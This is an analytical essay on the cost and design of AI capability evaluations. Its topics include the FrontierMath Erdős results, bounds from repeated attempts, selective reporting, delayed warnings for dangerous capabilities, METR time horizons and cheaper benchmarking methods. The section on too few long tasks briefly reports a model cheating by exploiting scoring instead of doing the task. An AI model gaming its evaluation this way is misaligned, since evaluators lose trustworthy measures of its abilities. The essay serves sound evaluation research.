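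Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

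| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

On these figures, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. But Epoch AI metered the original run at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, which brings the original run to about $37,000. That run also disproved conjecture 1, which dates from 1931, but Epoch AI left this out of the score because it had cost $405. With actual spending and conjecture 1 counted, the difference is even larger: the original run solved three conjectures for about $12,000 each, and the later attempts added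 two for about $90,000 each.

Of the two late successes, conjecture 571 seems to have needed a longer attempt, since its only solution cost more than any attempt in the original run. But GPT-6 Astra solved conjecture 548 for $363 after failing with a larger sum in the original run, so that success came from luck or the change in set-up. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the bill. Most of the rest went on conjectures the model never solved. Epoch AI did not design the extra attempts as an experiment, so they give only a rough idea of how much a larger budget helps.

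These results also qualify the claim that only averages need large samples. If Epoch AI had picked five of the 68 conjectures at random and spent its whole budget on them, it would have had a 67% chance of missing all five that GPT-6 Astra solved. Testing a few tasks in depth shows the most a model can do only if the evaluator picks the right tasks, and here even an expert couldn't have known which conjectures the model would solve.

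By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. So 12 of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's attempts were solved within two months of the announcement. Treating those failures as a sign that the conjectures were out of reach would therefore have been risky. The later solutions don't show that GPT-6 Astra could have solved them, though, because the solvers may have had stronger models or more money.

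### What successes and failures prove

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with the same probability on every attempt. If it succeeds on its only attempt, the 95% lower bound on that probability is just 5%, because an agent with a 5% success rate would still produce this result one time in 20. For n attempts with the same outcome, the bounds are:

if all succeed: success rate ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

if all fail: success rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

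| Attempts | Lower bound if all succeed | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 6 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

One success and one failure give equally weak estimates of an agent's success rate, but one genuine success is enough to show that the agent can do the task at all. No number of failures can show that it can't, because the upper bound on the success rate never reaches zero. After ten failures in ten attempts, a success rate of 26% is still plausible, and a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can retry freely.

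GPT-6 Astra failed about three times on each of the 56 conjectures in the last row of the earlier table, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 63% on a typical one. To lower that bound to 5% for a single conjecture, Epoch AI would need 59 failures, which would cost $17,700 at $300 per attempt. Doing this for all 63 unsolved conjectures would cost about $1.1 million.

Even then, the bound would apply only to that model, scaffold and budget. Failures at $300 don't rule out success at $600, as conjecture 571 illustrates. A success carries over much better, because anyone with the same model, tools and money has a chance of repeating it.

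An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. An agent in Epoch AI's test could find a correct proof and still run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Reading the agent's work can make a failure more informative. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. If we only counted these as two failures at the same kind of task, the success rate could still be as high as 78%. But the graders also saw that the agents had made no substantial progress on the research questions,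 which is stronger evidence of a real limitation than two near misses would be.

Successes need checking too, especially after many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, it would have an 82% chance of accepting at least one of 172 failures. Lean makes such errors very unlikely, whereas Apple's review would be much too lenient for this purpose.

A genuine first success can show evaluators where more attempts are worthwhile. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem. Epoch AI then tested the problem in its own scaffold and found that three models could solve it at least some of the time.

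### Can others check and compare the results?

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that others may be unable to reproduce an open-world evaluation, partly because live services and the internet keep changing. They recommend publishing the logs so that outsiders can check the analysis. That works if the claim is only that something happened once, but logs from one run can't show how often it would happen again. The logs can also be hundreds of millions of tokens long, so readers may miss important events. The app experiment also came after two dry runs that exposed faults in the set-up. Dry runs are sensible when looking for an upper limit, but they mean the published run was not the agent's first try at building the app.

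The team also accepts that these evaluations can't rank agents reliably, because chance may affect the result of a single run more than the choice of agent does. Carlini partly avoids this problem by giving the same compiler project to successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could. A difference that large is informative even with one project per model, although Carlini may also have become better at running the project.

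The Erdős results show how repeated attempts help detect smaller differences between models. If all five models were equally capable, two successes in the original run would both come from the same model about one time in five, so the scores alone are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better. But it later solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, each for less than $300, which puts the lower bound for its success rate on that conjecture at 61%. If the other four models had that success rate, all four would have failed their single attempts only about 2% of the time.

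Human help also makes it unclear how much of the success is due to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to record when, why and how people step in. Their own record is clear enough for readers to judge each intervention, including the decision to blame the crash on OpenClaw instead of the agent.

This works less well for the compiler. Their survey lists the human role there as "Monitoring", but Carlini reports that most of his effort went into designing the tests and the environment. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini built a new test system that compiled most of the files with GCC, so that each agent could work on a different part. Without him, the agents might never have finished the compiler. The experiment is good evidence of what a skilled engineer can achieve with $20,000 of compute, but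 weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone.

Open-world evaluations also depend on experts to judge the results. The team replies that experts notice shortcuts and partial successes that automatic scoring misses. But experts can disagree. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers and programming languages, was generally impressed by the code. Yet the first issue on the project's public list is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program most people write. Much of the disagreement was about which standard to apply, since the compiler was impressive for an AI agent but poor compared with professional software. This is why Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to state exactly what capability they are measuring.

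Automatic checking reduces the need for experts without removing it. Lean verified the Erdős proofs, but Bloom had to choose the conjectures, review some of the Lean statements and judge how much the solutions differed. He and Adamczewski tentatively count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74. Without Lean, experts have much more to do. They point to First Proof, another test of research mathematics, which needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions.

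### Which results get published

Evaluators who run only a few tasks choose which tasks to attempt, and they may publish only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". A company that attempts 50 projects, each with a 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one success to announce. The announcement would correctly show that the agent can do that project, but a reader who applied the table above would wrongly conclude that the agent's success rate was at least 5%. The table's bounds hold only if the evaluator commits to reporting the attempt before knowing how it ends.

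Selective reporting distorts costs even more. OpenAI's solutions to ten open mathematics problems attracted attention for costing only $2,000. thezvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the full cost would include any failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model. In Epoch AI's data, the cheapest solutions to the five Erdős conjectures cost $1,586 in total, but finding them cost more than $220,000 including failed attempts, about 140 times as much.

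The choice of tasks can also make agents look more capable at other kinds of work than they are. Compilers, rebuilt programs and formal proofs all let an agent check its progress with software. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents are much weaker at operating a computer through its screen, where they can manage only tasks 10 to 100 times shorter than in text. An evaluator who favours tasks that software can check well will miss that weakness.

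Evaluators do publish failures. The survey includes a Claude model that spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of a Pokémon game, and Kapoor's group published the two rejected research papers. But the group's six recommendations for open-world evaluations don't include announcing tasks in advance or reporting every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom did both in their main experiment by fixing all 68 conjectures beforehand and publishing every model's score. Evaluators with a single expensive task could do something similar by announcing the task, budget and number of attempts before the first run.

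## How late does a tight budget make the warning?

A capability test gives early warning only if it detects a dangerous capability soon after a model acquires it. Hard tasks usually cost the most to run, so an evaluator short of money is likely to drop them first and may then fail to notice when a model crosses a danger threshold. In 2025, Bova built a simulation to estimate how late the warning would be.

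### Bova's simulation

The simulation measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled human. Each doubling of that time adds one unit, so a task of difficulty x takes 2^x seconds. The simulation has four steps:

1. Forecast how often models will succeed at tasks of each length. Bova extended METR's trend in time horizons, which then doubled about every seven months, and predicted models' abilities every three months from 2025 to 2030. For each model, success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer. All the curves have the same slope, the average in METR's data.
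2. Forecast the cost of running each task. In METR's data, the cost typically doubled when the human time doubled.
3. Define a full evaluation. It covers tasks from the length at which the model succeeds 90% of the time to the length at which it succeeds 10% of the time, with the same number of tasks per unit of difficulty.
4. Cut the budget, drop the hardest tasks first and simulate the model's attempts at the rest.

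Bova repeated this with random outcomes and recorded how often the results showed that a model had reached a horizon of 2^20 seconds, or 291 hours. He describes this as roughly two weeks, which is right if the hours are counted around the clock, but it is more than seven weeks of work at 40 hours a week.

Let b be the difficulty of the easiest task in the full evaluation and u the difficulty of the hardest. The full cost is then proportional to 2^u − 2^b. With a fraction f of that money, the hardest affordable task has difficulty

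log₂(f × 2^u + (1 − f) × 2^b)

Suppose b is 16 and u is 24, so the tasks range from 18 hours to about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The model's horizon is in the middle, at difficulty 20.

| Share of full budget | Longest affordable task (human hours) | Doublings lost, out of 8 | Success rate on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,660 | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 2,339 | 1.0 | 16% |
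| 25% | 1,179 | 2.0 | 25% |
| 10% | 482 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 1% | 65 | 6.2 | 77% |

The last doubling of task length accounts for about half the cost of a full evaluation, so an evaluator with half the budget loses only that doubling. The evaluator can still afford tasks at the model's horizon until the budget falls to a seventeenth of the full cost.

A fixed dollar budget will reach that point quickly, because a full evaluation costs more each time models improve. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate and constant prices, a full evaluation costs eight times as much each year. An evaluator who can just afford one today could pay for an eighth of it in a year and less than a seventeenth after about 16 months.

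The hardest tasks may also cost more than Bova assumed. He adjusted his cost estimates because failed runs were typically cheaper in METR's data, but in the 2026 terminal tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's unsolved tasks cost more than six times as much as its solved ones.

### Two ways to score the same results

Bova compared two ways of measuring capability from the results. The first is similar to the usual count of tasks a model solves, but gives harder tasks more weight. It multiplies the success rate at each level of difficulty by the difficulty, then adds the products. Bova set the alarm at the score that a model at the 291-hour threshold would get.

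With this weighted score, the alarm went off late unless the budget was close to full. The larger the cut, the more likely it was that the alarm would not go off at all during the simulated period.

The worked example shows why. With a full budget, a model exactly at the threshold scores about 75 points. With a tenth of the budget, the same model scores about 59, because the tasks that the evaluator dropped contribute nothing. Each later model gets a new set of tasks centred on its own horizon, and each doubling of the horizon adds about 3.3 points. The score therefore reaches 75 only after five more doublings, or 35 months at Bova's seven months per doubling. With half the budget, the delay is about five months, and with a quarter, about 14. (These delays illustrate the pattern and are not Bova's own results.)

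The result is "never" partly because the simulation stops in 2030. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. At seven months per doubling, models would reach 291 hours in about September 2029. That leaves at most 15 months to detect the crossing, and any longer delay counts as no detection. Bova's measure of the typical delay includes only cases where the crossing is detected, so it leaves out the worst ones.

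An evaluator could remove much of the delay by lowering the alarm score. If testing on a tenth of the budget lowers the threshold model's score to 59, the alarm should go off at 59. A plain percentage could instead cause a false alarm, because in the example the threshold model's average success rate rises from 50% to 69% when the evaluator drops the hardest tasks.

Bova's other method, which METR uses to calculate time horizons, adjusts for difficulty automatically. It fits a logistic curve relating success to task length, then finds the length at which predicted success is 50%. In the simulation, this method showed no delay even under large budget cuts, and Bova recommends that evaluators use it more widely where appropriate.

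It works because results on short tasks help predict results on long ones. In the example, the threshold model succeeds at 90% of 18-hour tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1. At 73 hours, two doublings later, it succeeds 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. The odds on a logistic curve fall by the same factor with every doubling, so after two more doublings they will be 1 to 1. That puts the horizon at 291 hours, although the evaluator ran no tasks longer than 73 hours.

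### When short tasks mislead

The logistic fit had an advantage in Bova's test because the simulated successes came from logistic curves. The simulation shows that the method copes well with missing long tasks if success follows such a curve, but it can't show whether real models' success does.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced that assumption with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty rose almost steadily, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

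A similar flat stretch among longer tasks could cause a false alarm. An evaluator who tested only within it would see success hardly fall as tasks got longer, and might extrapolate to a horizon far beyond the true one. A steep stretch just beyond the longest affordable task would have the same effect. Ruling out either requires running some longer tasks. However, Nguyen and Fithian's results support Bova's decision to give all models the same slope. A shared slope predicted held-out data better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

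Bova also assumes that the evaluator brings out a model's full ability on every task the budget covers, so a budget cut removes whole tasks but never shortens a run. He lists measuring elicitation bias, the error from failing to bring out that full ability, as future work.

A token cap can reintroduce the delay that the logistic fit is supposed to avoid. Suppose a cap ends some of the 73-hour tasks too early and lowers the model's success rate on them from 75% to 60%. The odds of success then fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1 over two doublings of task length, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours. The evaluator would report a third of the true horizon. If the cap kept reducing horizons by the same factor, the warning would come about 11 months late if horizons double every seven months, or six months late if they double every four. With the sevenfold difference that AISI measured between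 small and large token budgets on hacking tasks, the delay would be 20 or 11 months.

When an evaluator has to save money, it is better to drop the longest tasks than to give every run too few tokens. Dropping those tasks does little harm to the fit if the logistic curve is roughly right, but too few tokens can bias the fit no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds. METR makes six runs per task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

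Errors in the human times also change when the warning comes. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks lack a valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. At four months per doubling, an evaluator who ignored those failures would report a crossing one and a half to two months late. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the crossing by nearly five months.

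### From test tasks to real work

Even an accurate horizon on test tasks may be a poor guide to when models can do real work of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates based on METR's tasks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

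OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update allows a rough check. It estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we treat these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logistic method gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. These results agree closely with Naam's partly by luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools.

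A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. An alarm based on test tasks could go off 20 months before agents could do equally long jobs inside OpenAI, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. For safety, an early alarm is better than a late one, but it may lead people to ignore the next. The gap may also be smaller for hacking than for research, because success in hacking is easier to check.

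### If only demonstrated capabilities count

In an earlier model, Bova, Di Stefano and Han assume that evaluators can order tests by the severity of the danger they detect. They take the highest level of danger an AI system has demonstrated as their estimate and don't extrapolate beyond it, so the estimate can never exceed the true level.

The model depends on a quantity called test sensitivity, r(y), which describes how good the tests are at detecting danger at level y. If a model's true level is y_t, the probability that testing shows it to be past a threshold y* is

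1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

When the model crosses the threshold, y_t equals y* and the probability of detection is zero. Detection becomes likely only as the model moves further past the threshold, and how quickly this happens depends on how well the tests cover the range just above it.

To compare this with the simulation, we can measure danger in doublings of the time horizon. With a constant sensitivity of 1 per doubling, the tests have a 63% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the model is one doubling past the threshold, and an 86% chance after two. The median delay is 0.7 doublings, or almost three months if the horizon doubles every four months. Halving the sensitivity doubles the median delay to five and a half months.

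If an evaluation has no tests above the threshold, r is zero there and the crossing goes undetected however far the model advances. A logistic fit could still have indicated the crossing from results on shorter tasks. A lack of hard tasks is therefore much more serious for evaluators who count only what a model has done, as they often do with dangerous capabilities. A token limit too small for the model to complete any task above the threshold would have the same effect.

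Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier, which track steady progress, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how late the warning can be. If an evaluator has no tests for the first four doublings past the threshold but very sensitive tests beyond that, a model's crossing could go unnoticed for about 16 months, but not for much longer. This approach depends on ordering dangers along a single scale, and a model that is good at hacking but poor at biology has no single level on that scale.

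Factors outside the tests can also delay the warning. Bova and colleagues argue that competition between developers and uncertainty about progress can prevent evaluators from developing good tests or decision-makers from acting on the results.

### Too few long tasks

METR has already run short of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Even in the larger suite that followed, only 5 of 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

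In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly 11 months of progress. An evaluator with a threshold at 24 hours couldn't have said whether the model had crossed it.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are difficult enough. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. In June, METR couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that Metavert links to cheating by the model. When a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, reviewers have to decide how to score the run. With only five very long tasks, a few such decisions can change the result a lot.

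More money for runs can't solve this problem, because the evaluator has to build new tasks and measure how long people take to complete them. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At $120 an hour, Ord's figure for a human engineer, four full attempts at a 291-hour task would cost about $140,000. Bova's formula leaves out this cost, though he lists research time and staff budgets among the costs that later versions should include. The evaluator can spread the cost over many models, but needs the money before the first one comes close to the threshold.

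In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

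The new tasks address the shortage but may be harder to score consistently, because some depend on human judgement. They also took time to arrive. When Nguyen and Fithian wrote their paper in October 2026, the last model on METR's plot was still Mythos Preview, added five months earlier, in May. That gap is longer than the recent doubling time. METR says it also sometimes skips models because its capacity is limited, and that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

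### Expensive capabilities become cheap

Falling prices are another reason to test deeply. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier points out that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly after a model first reaches it. An expensive test today can therefore show what many people will soon be able to afford. Cottier expected thorough and timely testing to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

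In this 2025 talk, he estimated that prices for a fixed level of performance were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but he was unsure whether they would keep falling that quickly. His example was performance on difficult science questions. Answering these takes much less text than hours of agent work, so prices for long agent tasks may fall at a different rate.

The network attack in Irregular's tests cost $965 per success. If the price falls ninefold each year, the same result will cost $107 after one year and $12 after two. If the price falls only threefold each year, a deliberately cautious assumption, the result will cost $322 after one year and $107 after two. If the price falls 900-fold each year, the result will cost about a dollar after one year.

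The same arithmetic shows how much warning a deep test can give. If an evaluator spends s times as much per task as an ordinary user, and prices fall by a factor of p each year, then

years of warning = log(s) / log(p)

An evaluator who spends 50 times as much as the ordinary user gets about 21 months of warning if prices fall ninefold a year, but only seven months if they fall 900-fold. If prices fall p-fold a year, a full year of warning requires spending p times as much as that user. Faster price falls therefore make deep testing more urgent and require it to go deeper.

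This forecast covers only capabilities that a current model can already demonstrate with enough money. New models may bring capabilities that no amount of spending would have revealed in older ones. A capability usually becomes cheap because a newer model provides it, and that model may have different safeguards and weaknesses.

Budgets at the expensive end of the curve are already normal for some users. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents per day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. GPT-6 Astra's runs in the terminal tests averaged $397 each, about a sixth of the median researcher's daily use.

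An evaluator could save money by waiting for prices to fall. If prices fall ninefold within a year, a $90,000 evaluation will then cost $10,000, but attackers will also be able to buy the same capability at the lower price.

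## Can cheaper runs replace expensive ones, or show where to spend?

An evaluator who can't wait for prices to fall can try to learn the same things for less money by dropping tasks that add little information, predicting expensive results from cheap ones, or running every task cheaply and saving the long runs for a few. These methods work fairly well for averages and rankings, but badly for tasks that no model has yet solved, which matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities.

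### Which tasks carry information

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. METR fits a similar curve for its time horizons, but uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task instead of an estimated difficulty.

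If a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task, the information that the task gives about its ability is

a² × p × (1 − p)

If p is the model's chance of solving a task, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 5% or 95%. Among equally discriminating tasks, one that the model solves about half the time therefore gives about as much information about its ability as five that it almost always solves or almost always fails. An adaptive test uses this by choosing each question based on the model's previous answers, while a fixed test gives every model the same small set of informative questions.

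*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with over 5,000 questions. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions predicted a language model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the full cost. With 25 questions, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random questions did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Most of the saving therefore came from asking fewer questions, which an evaluator can do without item response theory.

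*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on six benchmarks. Wherever adaptive tests could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90, they used at least 80% fewer questions. The largest reduction was 99.9%, from 5,694 questions to about six.

Most of these benchmarks test what models tend to do, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than what they can do. But Hugging Face reports similar savings on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where 100 of the 14,000 questions were enough to estimate scores to within about 2%.

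A short test can also show when a longer one is worth paying for. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40 questions were enough to distinguish 99.5% of the pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. An evaluator with a similar test of capability could repeat it after every update to a model and pay for deep runs only when the result changed. The test would still miss abilities that appear only in long runs.

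### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a collection of language tests with 65,000 examples in its core set. They could often cut the computation 100-fold or more, and sometimes 200-fold, while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face puts the best available reduction at 2- to 3.5-fold.

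Much of the difference comes from the size of the original benchmark. A score's precision depends on the number of examples that remain, not the share removed. A 200-fold cut to HELM still leaves 325 examples, while many agent benchmarks start with 50 tasks or fewer. Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing examples was much safer than removing whole datasets, because the choice of datasets had a large effect on the ranking. This fits Qiu's finding that tasks from many sources are more informative than the same number from a few.

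Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used results from eight benchmarks to reduce the number of tasks in agent evaluations. The method keeps only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. One benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in that range, too few for the method to work.

A reduced benchmark can rank agents well without reliably estimating their scores. Across Ndzomga's tests, the best methods of choosing tasks gave rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark. Even when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the reduced set ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. But the share of the variation in scores that it explained fell from 90% to 65% with unfamiliar scaffolds, and to 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents.

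Dropping the hardest tasks also distorts cost estimates. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reconstructed the costs of runs from the leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues. On 48 software repair tasks, an attempt at a task with a success rate below 30% cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for tasks between 30% and 70%. Projecting the full cost from the middle group alone would underestimate it by about 20%.

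This filter is a more serious problem for safety testing. It would remove 20 of those 48 tasks for being too hard, and a new model's first success at one of them might be the most important result of the evaluation. Adaptive testing can move up to harder tasks as a model improves, but only if some earlier model has solved them. If every model has failed a task, we can't tell from the data how hard it is beyond some minimum. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues excluded such questions before fitting their statistical model. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at the start, after major jumps in capability, and to check for drift.

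### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

Instead of dropping tasks, an evaluator can run them on a small budget and extend the capability curve. Suppose 100 tasks get one run each with 5 million tokens, at $0.20 per million. The total cost is $100, and the same runs also show how many tasks the model had solved by 1 million tokens. If the score y rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, then

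y(50) = y(5) + [log₁₀(50/5) / log₁₀(5/1)] × (y(5) − y(1))

with budgets in millions of tokens. On the curve from the earlier examples, the model succeeds 30% of the time at 1 million tokens and 37% at 5 million. The line then predicts 47% at 50 million.

The next table compares this prediction with spending the same money on runs of 50 million tokens, which cost $10 each. It gives the typical error in percentage points, assuming that every run uses its whole budget and that tasks cost nothing to build.

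| Total budget | Prediction if the line stays straight | Prediction if the slope halves after 5 million tokens | Long runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.0 | 8.6 | about 16 |
| $1,000 | 2.2 | 5.5 | about 5 |

With $100, the prediction from short runs is much better than ten long runs, even if the curve bends. With $1,000, a bend of this size makes long runs slightly better, because additional short runs provide no data on what happens after 5 million tokens.

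Real performance curves can flatten as budgets grow, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments on open-ended problems. Their results can be compared with how fast an agent would improve by repeatedly starting afresh and keeping the best solution. Making ten times as many independent attempts gives odds of 10 to 1 of having the best solution, which equals 400 Elo points. Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget when budgets were small, but all of them gained less at the largest budgets, so a straight line fitted to the early results would have predicted too much progress. The same comparison suggests when to stop extending a run and start a new one.

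Curves can also bend upwards. On AISI's simulated network attack, a line fitted to completions below 30 million tokens would have stayed at zero.

AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but it lists whether this is possible as an open question. Its paper on breaking capability curves into their components was still forthcoming when it described the work. A convincing method would have to predict large-budget results before anyone ran the evaluations, for models that weren't used to design it.

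### Tasks with no successes

When a model has never solved a task, a forecaster has almost nothing to fit a curve to. Ten failures at 5 million tokens are consistent with a success rate that stays at zero at any budget, and also with one that starts to rise at 10 million tokens.

Partial scores can help. The simulated attack has 32 steps, so an evaluator can plot how many the agent completes at each budget long before it completes them all. This works best if the steps are similarly difficult. If one is much harder than the others, the curve can rise smoothly and then flatten when the agent reaches that step.

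Predicting pass@k from a few runs has the same weakness. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task will fail all of its first ten attempts 90% of the time, yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. A model with no chance will also fail the first ten. To predict pass@1,000 for a benchmark, a forecaster has to assume how many of the unsolved tasks the model has a small chance of solving and how many it can't solve at all, and ten runs provide little evidence for that assumption.

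Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly avoid this problem by estimating probabilities instead of only counting successes. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a particular harmful behaviour, then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

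Estimating the probability of a behaviour without observing it is easiest when the behaviour is a specific piece of text, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it never produces in testing. It is much harder for an agent that works for hours. For example, many different sequences of commands could lead to a successful break-in, and each depends on how the target computer responds. The evaluator would usually have to count successes or find a measure of partial progress that predicts them.

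### Cheap rounds before expensive ones

An evaluator can also use cheap runs to decide where to spend more. Flash-HELM, a procedure from Perlitz and colleagues, ranks new language models this way. Each model first answers a small number of examples, which gives it a rough rank. Only models that appear to belong near the top go on to a larger, more precise test.

The procedure saves money because models far apart in the ranking are easy to put in order. On HELM, a quarter of the computation was enough to order models two places apart with an average error rate below 5%. For models much further apart, a hundredth or less was enough. Models next to each other in the ranking often changed places even when all the examples were used.

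Srinivasan and Menzies tested a similar idea, successive halving, for choosing a software agent. Every candidate gets the same amount of money in the first round, then the evaluator drops the lower-scoring half. The survivors share the money for the next round, and so on. They replayed past results for 34 agent runs on the 48 software repairs, with evaluation budgets from 1% to 25% of the $5,400 that testing everything would cost.

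Their main target was to pick, in 80% of decisions, an affordable agent whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable agent's. Successive halving reached this target for about $354, or 6.55% of the full cost. Choosing tasks at random required $756, and a version of Ndzomga's filter required $655.

The target is lenient because 48 tasks can't distinguish similar agents. If two agents disagree on m tasks and the same agent wins every time, the usual paired test gives

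p = 2 × (1/2)^m

This falls below 0.05 only when m is at least 6, so no gap smaller than 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points, can be significant. One agent that cost $34 to run on the whole set counted as indistinguishable from the $171 leader, although it scored 14.6 points lower. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the highest-scoring agent in 60.5% of decisions, and its choices scored 1.4 points below that agent on average.

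The researchers also assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each run beforehand. Under this assumption, successive halving was the cheapest method on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the seventh. Without that knowledge, and with a stricter count of decisions, it was cheapest on four.

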